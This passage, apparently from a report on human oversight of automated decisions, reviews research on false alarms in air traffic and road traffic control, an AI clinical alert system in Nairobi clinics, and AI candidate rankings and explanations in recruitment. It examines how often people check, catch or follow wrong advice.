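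Every prediction in these scenarios was correct, and the clinicians knew it. On a real ward, nurses do not know whether an alert is accurate, and an explanation that names the wrong vital sign could lead them to check the wrong thing. The interviews are good evidence of what would make clinicians willing to try a tool, but they did not test whether explanations help people reject false alerts. None of the participants had used AI-based decision support at work, so their views about long-term use were mostly expectations.

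### False alerts in traffic control rooms

A short-term conflict alert warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft are about to come too close, and is one of the last safeguards against a collision. For *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) reviewed all 315 such alerts recorded in one West African upper airspace between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers checked how many aircraft each alert involved and how far apart they were. They found that 313 of the alerts (99.4%) were false.

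Most of the false alerts (258) came from one technical fault. The system combines radar with position reports that aircraft broadcast, and when the two did not match, it showed one aircraft as two and warned of a conflict between them. In 29 of these alerts, neither position was that of a real aircraft. The other 55 false alerts involved two real aircraft that were far enough apart. Diack and colleagues attribute these mainly to controllers who closed an aircraft's flight record just before it left their airspace, probably to reduce the number of aircraft they had to manage.

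The researchers also surveyed 26 controllers, of whom 73% said that false alerts increased their workload and 38% said that false alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic situation. Most controllers analysed an alert before acknowledging it, but 27% simply suppressed it. Those who suppressed alerts blamed their frequency, although the system recorded only about one a day for the whole airspace. The near-certainty that an alert was false may have mattered more.

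No incident occurred during the period, possibly because controllers had other, more reliable warnings of conflicts further ahead. Even so, the formula at the start of this section suggests that they should check each alert. Only 2 of the 315 alerts were real, so the benefit of catching a real one has to outweigh the effort of about 158 checks, and preventing a collision far outweighs that. Suppressing the alert after months of false ones is an understandable mistake.

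Older experiments in a traffic management simulator at the Georgia Tech Research Institute seem to suggest the opposite. Operators using software to detect road incidents performed better with a system that raised many false alarms but also detected a high share of incidents quickly. In a follow-up, the researchers further raised both the false alarm rate and the share of incidents detected, and operators again performed better. The researchers found no evidence that the extra false alarms harmed performance or increased workload.

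The two results are compatible because the false alarms had different causes. In the road system, extra false alarms came with more detected incidents, which can be a worthwhile trade-off. The West African false alerts had no such benefit. Showing each aircraft only once would remove 258 of them without missing any real conflicts. But only 2 of the remaining 57 alerts would be real, so controllers would also have to stop closing flight records early.

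The hit rate also affects what people do when there is no alert. Researchers use "compliance" to mean a person's response to an alert, and "reliance" to mean their willingness to attend to something else while the system is silent. False alarms mainly weaken compliance, and misses mainly weaken reliance. An operator whose system catches nearly every incident can safely do other work during quiet periods, which may justify some unnecessary checks caused by false alarms. If the system often misses incidents, the operator has to keep watching the road as well as answering alerts.

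The choice of alert threshold also depends on how much staff time each check takes. Suppose 20 false alerts accompany each real one. If a road operator needs ten seconds to look at a camera image, the false alerts take a little over three minutes. If each requires a five-minute meeting between a nurse and a doctor, they take 200 staff minutes. The road operator might welcome a lower threshold, while the hospital would have to raise its own or reduce the staff time needed for the first check, perhaps by having one nurse look at the patient before calling anyone.

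The Georgia Tech experiments do not prove that false alarms are harmless, because the systems with more false alarms also had higher hit rates, and better detection may have hidden some harm. A simulator also cannot easily reproduce the effect of a year of false alerts. Alerts can cause delays just by arriving while someone is busy with another one. Bandlow, Jones and colleagues modelled this queueing for physical security systems in *The impact of false and nuisance alarms on the design optimization* and found that even low rates of false and nuisance alarms can lengthen response times.

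### Green, yellow and red

An alert system with a single threshold has to treat a vague suspicion and a probable emergency the same way. Tiered alerts use two or more thresholds. The highest tier interrupts the person, and a lower tier leaves a notice to open when they have time. This can keep the interrupting alerts credible without hiding weaker evidence. People may also be more forgiving of a false warning if the system presented it as uncertain. Extra tiers help only if people respond to them differently, and someone who sees four alert colours may respond as if there were only two.

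Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a system of this kind with OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, provide most of the care. They write their notes as usual, and a tool called AI Consult reviews the notes in the background. The clinician then has to decide whether the tool's objection is right. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe three responses:

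- Green is a tick, meaning that the tool found no concerns.
- Yellow is a ringing bell for a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up for a safety-critical concern, which the clinician has to view and acknowledge before continuing. They can still keep their original decision.

An earlier version required clinicians to click a button for advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The new version ran whenever they finished an important field, such as the diagnosis. Penda had first tried running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change it. Before the green tick was added, clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming.

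Setting the thresholds took repeated trials. Penda continued to issue red alerts for missing vital signs, because a diagnosis depends on them. It relaxed the rule for missing details of the patient's history, which had produced too many pop-ups. In one early version, acknowledging a red alert triggered another review of unfinished notes, which could produce another red alert. Watching clinicians at work, the designers also found that heavy use slowed the system's responses so much that advice arrived too late. They cut the average response time to less than three seconds.

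Even after this work, red alerts were common. At the start of the study, the tool's first response was red in at least one category in about 45% of visits. By the end, this share had fallen to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 45% to 50% among those who did not. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians could also have learned what to write to avoid red alerts, and it is difficult to tell from written notes which of these happened.

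Clinicians did not always act on the alerts they saw. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda then improved the tool's reliability, appointed peer coaches and showed clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Penda made these changes close together, so the study cannot separate the effect of the interface from that of the coaching.

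The rate of unresolved alerts is a risky target, because clinicians can lower it by accepting every red alert, including the wrong ones. A mandatory click is also weak evidence of attention. *Seeing the Unseen Through Fixation Dynamics* (Li, 2026) found that some people who missed alerts in simulated air traffic control had looked straight at them without noticing them.

Independent physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had seen the tool's advice. The table shows the share of visits in which they found an error, grouped by the tool's final colour for that part of the visit.

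| Final colour | Error in history | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 14.5% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours ranked the risk correctly in these three areas, but not for the choice of diagnostic tests, where the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. The physicians still found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended in green, so a clinician who reads the tick as approval would be wrong quite often. A neutral sign that the review has finished might be safer. The percentages are approximate because the physicians agreed only modestly about what counted as an error.

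### Whether fewer errors helped patients

After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. If this 3.4-minute difference is typical, clinicians spent about an extra hour for each diagnostic error they avoided, though they also avoided treatment errors in that time. The share of patients who did not feel better after eight days was 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

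*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same network, which enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

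An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. These alerts were clearly far more credible than the West African conflict alerts, although the 92% is not quite a positive predictive value, since good advice may make no difference to the patient. Clinicians nevertheless followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. So at least 150 of the 232 alerts they did not follow at all contained good advice. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of all cases. Credible alerts alone did not solve the problem, and this time nobody added incentives to use the tool.

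Some clinicians found the alerts valuable. One told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her refer a child she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A trial can miss such rare benefits if most patients recover whatever the clinician does. This trial may also have underestimated the tool's effect because it began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same clinics, so clinicians without the tool could have learned from colleagues who had used it.

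In the trial's strongest positive result, reviewers of clinicians' notes were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used the tool. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) presents this as better decision-making, but a tool that reads notes and prompts for more detail will improve the notes even if the care stays the same. The trial found no clear improvement in antibiotic prescribing for fever or in the treatment of high blood pressure.

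In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), physicians at two Nigerian clinics examined and treated the same patients as the health workers, so they did not have to rely on notes alone when assessing the care plans. They did not know which plans had AI assistance, and laboratory tests provided a further check. Such a study can measure whether decisions fit the patient, but a primary care trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in outcomes such as death and hospital admission, according to estimates reported by Agweyu and colleagues.

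## Recruiters working from an AI ranking of candidates

A screening dashboard typically ranks applicants by a suitability score and shows a few keywords from each CV, with the full documents a click or two away. European law treats this use of AI as high-risk. The recruiter decides whom to invite, so a person formally makes the decision. But the overview page doesn't show whether a score is right, and the recruiter can choose whom to invite without opening any of the full documents.

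Checking takes time that recruiters often lack. *The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024) cites an average of 250 applications at international companies. At three minutes each, reading them all takes twelve and a half hours. A recruiter who reads only the top 20 finishes in an hour, but then only the software has assessed the other 230 applicants.

Recruiters also get little chance to learn from mistakes. A nurse who dismisses a real alert may find out the same day, but the quality of a hire shows only in later job performance, as Langer, König and Busch (2020) point out in *Changing the means of managerial work*, and recruiters never see how rejected applicants would have performed. An interviewer may notice that an overrated applicant lacks a qualification, but an underrated applicant is rejected without an interview, so the recruiter sees no sign of the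 error. A recruiter could therefore use software that loses a third of the best applicants and still believe after a year that it works well. The software's training data may have the same gap. According to *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (2024), screening models learn from previous hiring decisions, which contain no evidence of how the rejected applicants would have performed.

### An experiment with planted errors

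Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, avoided this problem by inventing the applicants. Their 93 participants in Graz, Austria, were mostly full-time students with an average age of 23, and only ten had experience in human resources. They played HR professionals filling two posts, first the head of a marketing department and then the manager of a psychosocial facility. For each post, they had up to ten minutes to choose and rank five of ten applicants. The researchers had designed five of the ten to be better suited.

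The dashboard had three levels. The first listed all ten applicants with their scores. The second showed one applicant's education, work experience and personality, and had further pages comparing these with the job requirements. The third held a transcript of the applicant answering a chatbot's questions about their personality. For each post, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title, "Magister", it did not recognise. Nobody could discover these errors without going to the second level.

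Participants received one of three instructions. The control group read a basic description of the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that they should therefore check all relevant information before deciding. A third group read that data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. The researchers also varied the overview page. Half of the participants saw a single percentage for each applicant, and the other half saw separate five-point ratings for education, abilities and personality.

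To measure verification, the researchers recorded how long participants spent on each level, how often they clicked and how many pages they opened.

| Average per participant | Control | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-level detail pages opened, first post | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds on chatbot transcripts, second post | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Correct selections out of five, first post | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
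| Correct selections out of five, second post | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of their decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

Warned participants opened nearly twice as many detail pages for the first post, but they did not select significantly more of the right people. For the second post, the only significant increases were in their use of the chatbot transcripts, although the planted errors were already visible one level above them. People who are warned that errors exist may check more without knowing where to look.

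The task was also too easy to reveal much. Every group averaged more than four correct selections out of five, while choosing at random would give 2.5 on average. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement. Warned participants rated their own decisions more highly than the control group did, so an employer who evaluated such a warning by recruiters' self-ratings would probably conclude that it worked.

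The responsibility notice made people feel more responsible (3.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6 in the control group), but they did not check significantly more. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in any experiment expect to be evaluated, which could have made all three groups feel responsible to some extent. The content may also matter, because the warning gave people a reason to think they would find something by checking, while the notice mainly told them that checking was their duty.

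Participants who saw a single percentage spent 106 seconds on the overview page for the first post and 63 for the second, compared with 181 and 106 for those who saw three ratings. Both groups checked the other levels equally and chose equally well. The researchers recommend avoiding highly aggregated scores, but this goes further than their results. They acknowledge that a page with one number per applicant takes less time to read than a page with three, so the shorter time is weak evidence of carelessness.

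Across all groups, people who used the second level more also chose better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49. Checking may have helped them, but careful people may also open more pages and judge applicants better for other reasons. The experiment assigned the warning at random, so comparing people who did and did not receive it is a better test of whether more checking improves selection. That comparison did not show an improvement.

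### Which applicants get a look

Malin and colleagues appear to have reanalysed the same experiment, since the sample, tasks and planted errors match. They traced the order in which each participant opened pages, which gave 186 paths, two per person. In 31 of these paths, the participant opened no applicant's details, and all 31 of those selections contained errors.

Participants who did look gave more attention to the top of the list. The highest-ranked applicant was the most viewed 36 times for the first post and 20 times for the second, while the last three received little attention. If the AI scores an applicant too low, fewer people are therefore likely to notice the mistake.

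The researchers then measured how evenly each participant had divided their viewing among the ten applicants. Those who divided it more evenly selected fewer unsuitable applicants, which seems to be partly because they also opened more second-level pages. Opening more chatbot transcripts made no significant difference.

The two analyses report compatible findings about warnings. Kupfer and colleagues found that the error warning increased some kinds of checking. Malin and colleagues report that neither the warning nor the responsibility notice moderated the link between even search and good selection, meaning that neither changed how much searching evenly helped participants. A warning can still make people search more, and this is roughly what the second analysis found. Warned participants viewed more second-level pages than the control group and also chose slightly better.

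That last result conflicts with the first analysis, which found no improvement in selection. Malin and colleagues used a different measure of selection quality and left out the 31 paths without any search. Leaving them out makes the comparison less reliable, because the warning may affect whether someone opens any details. Kupfer and colleagues compared all 93 participants as randomly assigned, so their analysis is the fairer test of the warning.

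Malin and colleagues recommend showing applicants unranked or in random order. This might spread attention more evenly, but the experiment did not test it. Starting at the top is also sensible if the ranking is good, and with 250 applicants, a random order would lose most of the time the software saves. As a compromise, the employer could shuffle the shortlist and mix in a few low-ranked applicants without marking them. If recruiters kept inviting those applicants, the employer would have some of the feedback that is normally missing.

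### A ranking before or after the recruiter's own choice

Software can also withhold the ranking until the recruiter has looked at the applicants. Langer, König and Busch tested this with 122 people, most of them students, who played hiring managers at a telecommunications company. In each of five rounds, they could listen to six applicants introduce themselves in one-minute recordings, and then chose one as a sales manager. One group had no ranking. Another saw a ranking before listening, and a third saw it after making an initial choice, which they could then change. The ranking placed two applicants in each of three grades.

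The ranking did not significantly improve performance, whether people saw it first or afterwards. The task was again easy, and by the last two rounds nearly everyone chose a top-grade applicant. Seeing the ranking first did not make people significantly faster either. That group averaged 442 seconds in the first round, compared with 423 for people without a ranking and 466 for those who saw it afterwards. By the fifth round, all three groups averaged between 260 and 277 seconds. People might save more time once they know a system well, but in this experiment they had no information about how reliable the system was.

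People who saw the ranking after making their own choice were more satisfied with their decisions than the other two groups, and their confidence in their ability to select staff rose more. The ranking matched their first choice in 84% of cases, so they may have taken the match as praise.

The experiment gives a reason to expect that recruiters would like choosing first. But the ranking was always right, so the experiment cannot show whether choosing first helps them resist a wrong one. Experiments that force people to record a first judgment and then give them wrong advice test that better.

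### Less effort with better software

Students who spend ten minutes on a new dashboard may behave differently from people who screen applications for a living. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelancing platform and had each review 44 applications for a software engineering job. They had to select every applicant whose mathematical ability was above a certain threshold, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so Dell'Acqua knew the correct answer for each.

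The recruiters worked either without AI or with one of three systems, which were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Those with a system knew how accurate it was. After four applications without AI, they practised on eight with it and learned after each whether they had decided correctly. The main test was the remaining 32 applications, without feedback. Recruiters had to click a button to read each section of an application, so Dell'Acqua could record what they looked at and how long they took.

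Recruiters with the 75% system judged the applications more accurately than those with the 85% system. They spent more time on each application, put in more effort and were less likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically. They also got better at working with their system.

Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which checking takes effort. In a simplified version, a correct decision is worth 1, the effort of checking subtracts 0.2, and a recruiter who checks always gets the right answer. Checking is then worth 0.8. If the system is right 75% of the time, following it without checking is worth 0.75, so the recruiter checks. If the system is right 85% of the time, following it is worth 0.85, so the recruiter stops checking, and the accuracy of the final decisions falls from 100% to 85%. In the model, recruiters who stop checking are making a reasonable choice about how to spend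 their effort, although Ethan Mollick, in a popular account quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes the recruiters with the better AI as having become lazy and careless.

As with the doctors checking DocBot, the result depends on recruiters being able to beat the better system when they try. The comparison between the two groups also does not show that either did better than the 85% system would have done alone, which an employer would want to know before choosing worse software. The model suggests that making checking easier would be a more attractive option. If the effort of checking fell from 0.2 to 0.1, checking would be worth 0.9, making it worthwhile even with the 85% system. A dashboard that puts the relevant part of the CV beside the score, instead of two clicks away, might do this.

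The more experienced recruiters accounted for the difference between the two systems. They were better than inexperienced recruiters at improving on the weaker AI's advice, but they did worse with the better AI, and their independence hurt their performance when the AI was perfect. The professors in the ear-diagnosis study were similarly independent, with mixed results.

Recruiters can follow software without trusting it. In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) showed 694 French professionals two CVs for an HR manager job, one of which fitted the job description much better. Some participants also saw a recommendation for either the better or the weaker CV, from either an algorithm or the head of a recruitment agency.

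| Recommendation | Share who ranked the weaker CV first |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| Human expert, wrong | 40.0% |
| Algorithm, wrong | 55.4% |

The participants said they trusted the human expert more, but the algorithm's wrong advice influenced them more than the expert's did. Its correct advice did not significantly widen the gap between their scores for the two CVs. The researchers suggest that people may have assumed the algorithm had noticed something they had missed. In an exploratory analysis, participants with more expertise in recruitment were no less likely to follow the algorithm's wrong advice, and if anything more likely. More than a third of the participants who received no advice also preferred the weaker CV, so the difference between the two was less obvious than the researchers had intended.

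### Bias that no single application shows

In all these experiments, an error was a wrong assessment of one applicant. A ranking can also be unfair to a whole group even if a recruiter would not call any individual score wrong.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, 500 from each of two groups with the same range of qualifications. A fair score would average 60 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10, but the software takes four points off everyone in the second group. It shortlists people who score at least 73. A recruiter who opens an application from the second group might see a 70 that should have been a 74, and a four-point difference is well within normal disagreement about a CV. Yet if the scores follow a normal curve, the shortlist will contain about 48 people from the first group and 22 from the second. Checking all 70 would only confirm that they are well qualified. The about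 26 people missing from the second group are further down the list, where recruiters look least.

The catch rate is of little use here because no single output is clearly wrong. Recruiters may also pass the bias on. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of language models' opinions on workplace questions, describes an experiment in which people received recommendations from a racially biased AI. They chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, whereas people without AI chose from the different groups at equal rates. When two candidates are about equally good, a recruiter can justify choosing either, so someone reviewing each decision later might find nothing to object to.

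To see the bias, someone has to compare candidates. The simplest view shows the share of each group that the software shortlists beside the share that recruiters invite. In the example, the software shortlists 9.7% of the first group and 4.5% of the second. If recruiters then invite the two groups in the same proportions, their review has not corrected the bias. The share invited also matters because recruiters can add a bias of their own when they override a fair ranking.

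This view needs a lot of applications. With 100 applicants instead of 1,000, the shortlist would contain about five people from one group and two from the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A recruiter filling one vacancy therefore cannot see the pattern, so the employer has to assign someone to monitor the figures across many vacancies. That person needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, information the recruiter may have good reason not to see. A gap in the figures is only a reason to investigate, because the groups may differ in relevant experience. Comparing applicants with similar qualifications would help to show whether this explains the gap.

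Another method is to give the software two applications that differ in only one respect. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) uses this method to study a language model's preference for CVs it wrote itself, a bias that figures on ethnicity or gender could easily miss. The researchers had several models produce new versions of human-written CVs, describing the same candidates, then asked a model to choose between its own version and one by a person or another model. Human annotators who did not know where each text came from also compared the versions, which helps to distinguish a preference for the model's own writing from a preference for better writing. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) likewise reports a preference independent of the candidate's quality.

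A recruiter looking at one polished CV cannot tell that its high score comes partly from the writing tool the applicant used. Testing the software on matched pairs of CVs can reveal this before an employer adopts it, and requires no personal data about real applicants. But this method finds only the biases that someone thinks to test for. Changing the name on a CV, for instance, would not reveal that the software gives lower scores for a school or neighbourhood that is common in one group.

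## HR managers reading explanations of a candidate ranking

If recruiting software explained its ranking of an applicant, a recruiter might notice a mistake without reading the whole CV. Few products seem to offer this. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, examined dashboards advertised by HR software companies and found that most did not even indicate that an AI had produced the results. One commercial tool placed an applicant first, with an A grade, above others with a substantially higher "skill match", and nothing on the screen explained why.

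The researchers rebuilt this dashboard for an experiment with 410 HR managers in Germany. Everyone first saw a plain version that listed each applicant's rank, name and skill match. They then saw a second version with one of three explanations, chosen at random.

| Explanation | What it gives | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Important features | The factors behind one applicant's rank, without their weights | First place: expected salary, work experience |
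| "What if?" (counterfactual) | A change that would alter one applicant's rank | Third place: would be first with five more years of job experience |
| Ranking criteria (global) | The general rules for all applicants | More than five years' experience, expected salary below €50,000, additional qualifications |

With each type of explanation, the reader has to fill in missing information. The only important feature listed for the third applicant was "expected salary", without the amount or how much it counted. According to the "what if" version, the second applicant would rank higher with an expected salary below €53,000, so the reader has to infer that this applicant is asking for at least that much. With the ranking criteria, the reader has to find out which applicants meet them.

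### Higher ratings without better understanding

The managers rated each dashboard on whether it was trustworthy, transparent, comprehensible and useful, and on whether they could act on it. Average ratings rose with all three explanations, from 3.10 to 3.31 for important features, from 2.81 to 3.10 for "what if" and from 2.85 to 3.11 for ranking criteria.

Kalff and Simbeck also measured objective understanding, meaning how well people answer factual questions about what they see. Participants judged five statements, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills", by choosing "yes", "no" or "you can't tell". Someone guessing at random would get 1.67 right on average.

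The researchers grouped the managers by AI literacy, the ability to understand, use and critically assess AI systems. The managers rated themselves on 15 statements, such as one about being able to explain in general terms how machine learning works. The table gives the average number of correct answers before and after the explanation appeared. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Explanation | Low AI literacy | Medium | High |
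|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| "What if?" | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Only one of the nine groups improved significantly, and four got significantly worse. With nine comparisons, some of the smaller changes could be due to chance, but the decline with ranking criteria is more convincing because it appears at every level of literacy. The same managers had rated that dashboard higher than the plain one. An explanation may lead people to answer "yes" or "no" when the correct answer is still "you can't tell".

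The gain among highly literate readers of important features is by far the largest change, but part of it is probably chance too. Everyone first saw the same plain dashboard, on which these managers scored 1.98 and the other two highly literate groups scored 2.29 and 2.48. A group that scores unusually low once tends to score closer to the average next time, whatever it sees. If these managers had started at about 2.4 like the others, they would have gained about 1.0 instead of 1.4. Kalff and Simbeck call the result astonishing and mention random variation as a possible cause.

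The fixed order adds to the uncertainty because practice could have raised the second score and boredom could have lowered it. No group saw the plain dashboard twice, so the size of these effects is unknown. Comparing only the second scores avoids this problem if the questions were equally hard for every version. Highly literate managers scored 3.35 with important features, 2.55 with "what if" and 2.04 with ranking criteria, so important features are probably the easiest of the three for them to use. How much important features help compared with no explanation is less certain.

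On the plain dashboard, managers who rated their AI literacy as high did worse than those who rated it as low in all three comparisons. Kalff and Simbeck suspect overconfidence, but careless answers could produce the same pattern. Someone who agrees with every statement about their own skills appears highly literate, and if they then answer the questions at random, they score 1.67 on average. Either way, self-rated AI literacy is a poor basis for choosing overseers.

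### Explanations of wrong advice

Kalff and Simbeck asked only about what the dashboard displayed, so their study could not determine whether explanations help people notice a wrong ranking. For example, a recruiter may understand that the software marked an applicant down for lacking a degree but not know that the applicant has one.

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) tested this more directly in five online experiments. A total of 1,403 students and HR employees screened applicants for a job as head of quality management at a car company. Each person read 16 two-page CVs and judged whether each applicant met a list of criteria. Half of the applicants did. A control group received no advice, while the others received advice that was right for about 75% of the CVs.

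Wrong advice lowered accuracy more than correct advice raised it. Across the five experiments, people given wrong advice were right 9 to 12 percentage points less often than the control group, and people given correct advice were right 3 to 8 points more often.

Three of the experiments, with 791 students, compared AI advice with and without an explanation. Two explained the advice with a heatmap that coloured words in the CV, with darker shades for words that had more influence on the advice. The third used a bar for each criterion, green if the applicant fully met it and red if not.

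| Share of correct decisions | Heatmap, 60 seconds per CV | Heatmap, no time limit | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 70.6% | 72.7% | 72.0% |
| AI advice, no explanation | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.6% |
| AI advice with explanation | 74.4% | 73.6% | 74.3% |
| All AI advice, when right | 78.4% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| All AI advice, when wrong | 61.1% | 62.1% | 63.0% |

Because each decision was between "suitable" and "unsuitable", the last row is also the catch rate. Explanations did not significantly change it in any of the experiments. The odds of rejecting wrong advice with explanations were 1.26, 0.75 and 1.07 times the odds without them. The first figure is compatible with a moderate benefit, but the second, from an experiment in which people had unlimited time, is below 1.

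Accepting every recommendation without reading any CVs would have produced about 75% correct decisions, slightly more than any of these groups achieved. The students rejected about six in ten wrong recommendations, but also more than a fifth of the correct ones, which were three times as common.

Cecil and colleagues expected the bars to make some errors easy to spot, such as when every bar was green but the AI rated the applicant unsuitable. Instead, when the advice was wrong, the bars raised people's confidence in their decisions by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale without significantly improving those decisions.

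None of the explanation experiments included a group of HR employees. An earlier experiment in the series gave 242 HR employees advice without explanations, and they resisted wrong advice about as poorly as students did (55.9% correct, compared with 57.6%). But they averaged only three years of HR experience, so the comparison is weak evidence about veteran recruiters.

Explanations made wrong advice more influential in a newer hiring experiment. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people, 88 with some recruiting experience, to rate six applicants for an insurance and finance clerk job. The system's suitability scores were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw bars showing how five features, such as English skills and final grade, had raised or lowered the score.

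For the underrated applicants, the researchers also made the bars wrong. One applicant's CV listed fluent English, but the bar for English was negative. Anyone who compared the two could have found the mistake, yet people with explanations stayed closer to the wrong scores than people without them. They also felt they understood the system better (3.04 versus 2.58 on a five-point scale). Explanations made no significant difference when the scores were accurate. This analysis was exploratory, and all the errors went in the same direction, but Hunsicker and colleagues had warned before collecting data that explanations might simply persuade people.

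Explanations can raise overall accuracy in the same way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice that was based on several kinds of data and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each kind of data and a written explanation. The second group accepted more of the correct advice (77.4%, compared with 67.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4%, compared with 43.8%). Overall, it made a higher share of appropriate decisions (66.9%, compared with 61.8%).

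The signal-detection measure d′, which here reflects how well people told correct AI advice from incorrect advice, hardly changed (about 0.3 without the extra information and 0.4 with it), so people had mainly become more willing to agree with the AI. This helps when the AI is usually right, but if the same rates applied to an AI that was wrong more than about 53% of the time, the extra information would do more harm than good.

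### Making a check cheaper than redoing the task

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Showing how the AI reached its answer is usually not enough, because an AI can have a credible reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a right one. A person who spots a bad reason may reject a right answer, and if they don't, they still have to solve the problem from scratch to check it.

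Highlighting parts of a text can be enough to check one answer but not another. Highlighting the sentence that gives Einstein's birthplace settles where he was born, if the source is reliable. Highlighting the enthusiastic sentences in a film review does not settle whether the reviewer liked the film, because the conclusion may be scathing. A heatmap on a CV is more like the film review example, since it draws attention to what the AI used and away from what it missed.

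Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation made the AI's answer verifiable. It did in five, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. The combination also did better in three of the other 24, but in those three it did so even without the explanations. However, Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations made the answer verifiable, and knowing the results may have influenced them.

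Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, take into account the effort of checking, much as Dell'Acqua's model does for recruiters. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people won't check.

Their experiments are the best evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no clear difference. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide and took a lot of effort to solve, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall.

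The format of the explanation also mattered. When it listed the route as written directions ("left, up, right"), people relied on wrong suggestions about as much as with no explanation. When the route changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people tried this version. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, which supports the idea that they were weighing effort against reward.

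A recruiting dashboard could make checking easier in a similar way. In the Graz experiment, the software underrated an applicant because it did not recognise the title "Magister". If the dashboard displays a feature weight, "Education: −15 points", the recruiter has to read the CV to find the mistake, because the deduction looks reasonable for someone with little education. If it instead displays "Education: no degree found", with a link to the CV's education section, an Austrian recruiter who follows the link will see the title and know at once that the software missed it.

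An example with invented numbers shows why this could change what recruiters do. If one score in ten is wrong and a recruiter would spend up to 20 minutes to avoid a wrong score, a check that finds every error is worth two minutes per applicant on average. Reading the whole CV takes three minutes, so the recruiter skips it. Following the link takes 15 seconds and is worth 30 seconds even if it reveals only a quarter of the errors, so the recruiter has a reason to do it.

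The link has to lead to the whole section of the CV, because a link to only the lines the software used would hide anything it overlooked. If the software counted one job and missed another, the manager would see only the line for the first job, which would look correct. The link also cannot show whether 15 points is a fair deduction for lacking a degree. A manager cannot confirm from a CV that an applicant deserves a 74 in the way an air traffic controller can see that a proposed flight path crosses another aircraft's.

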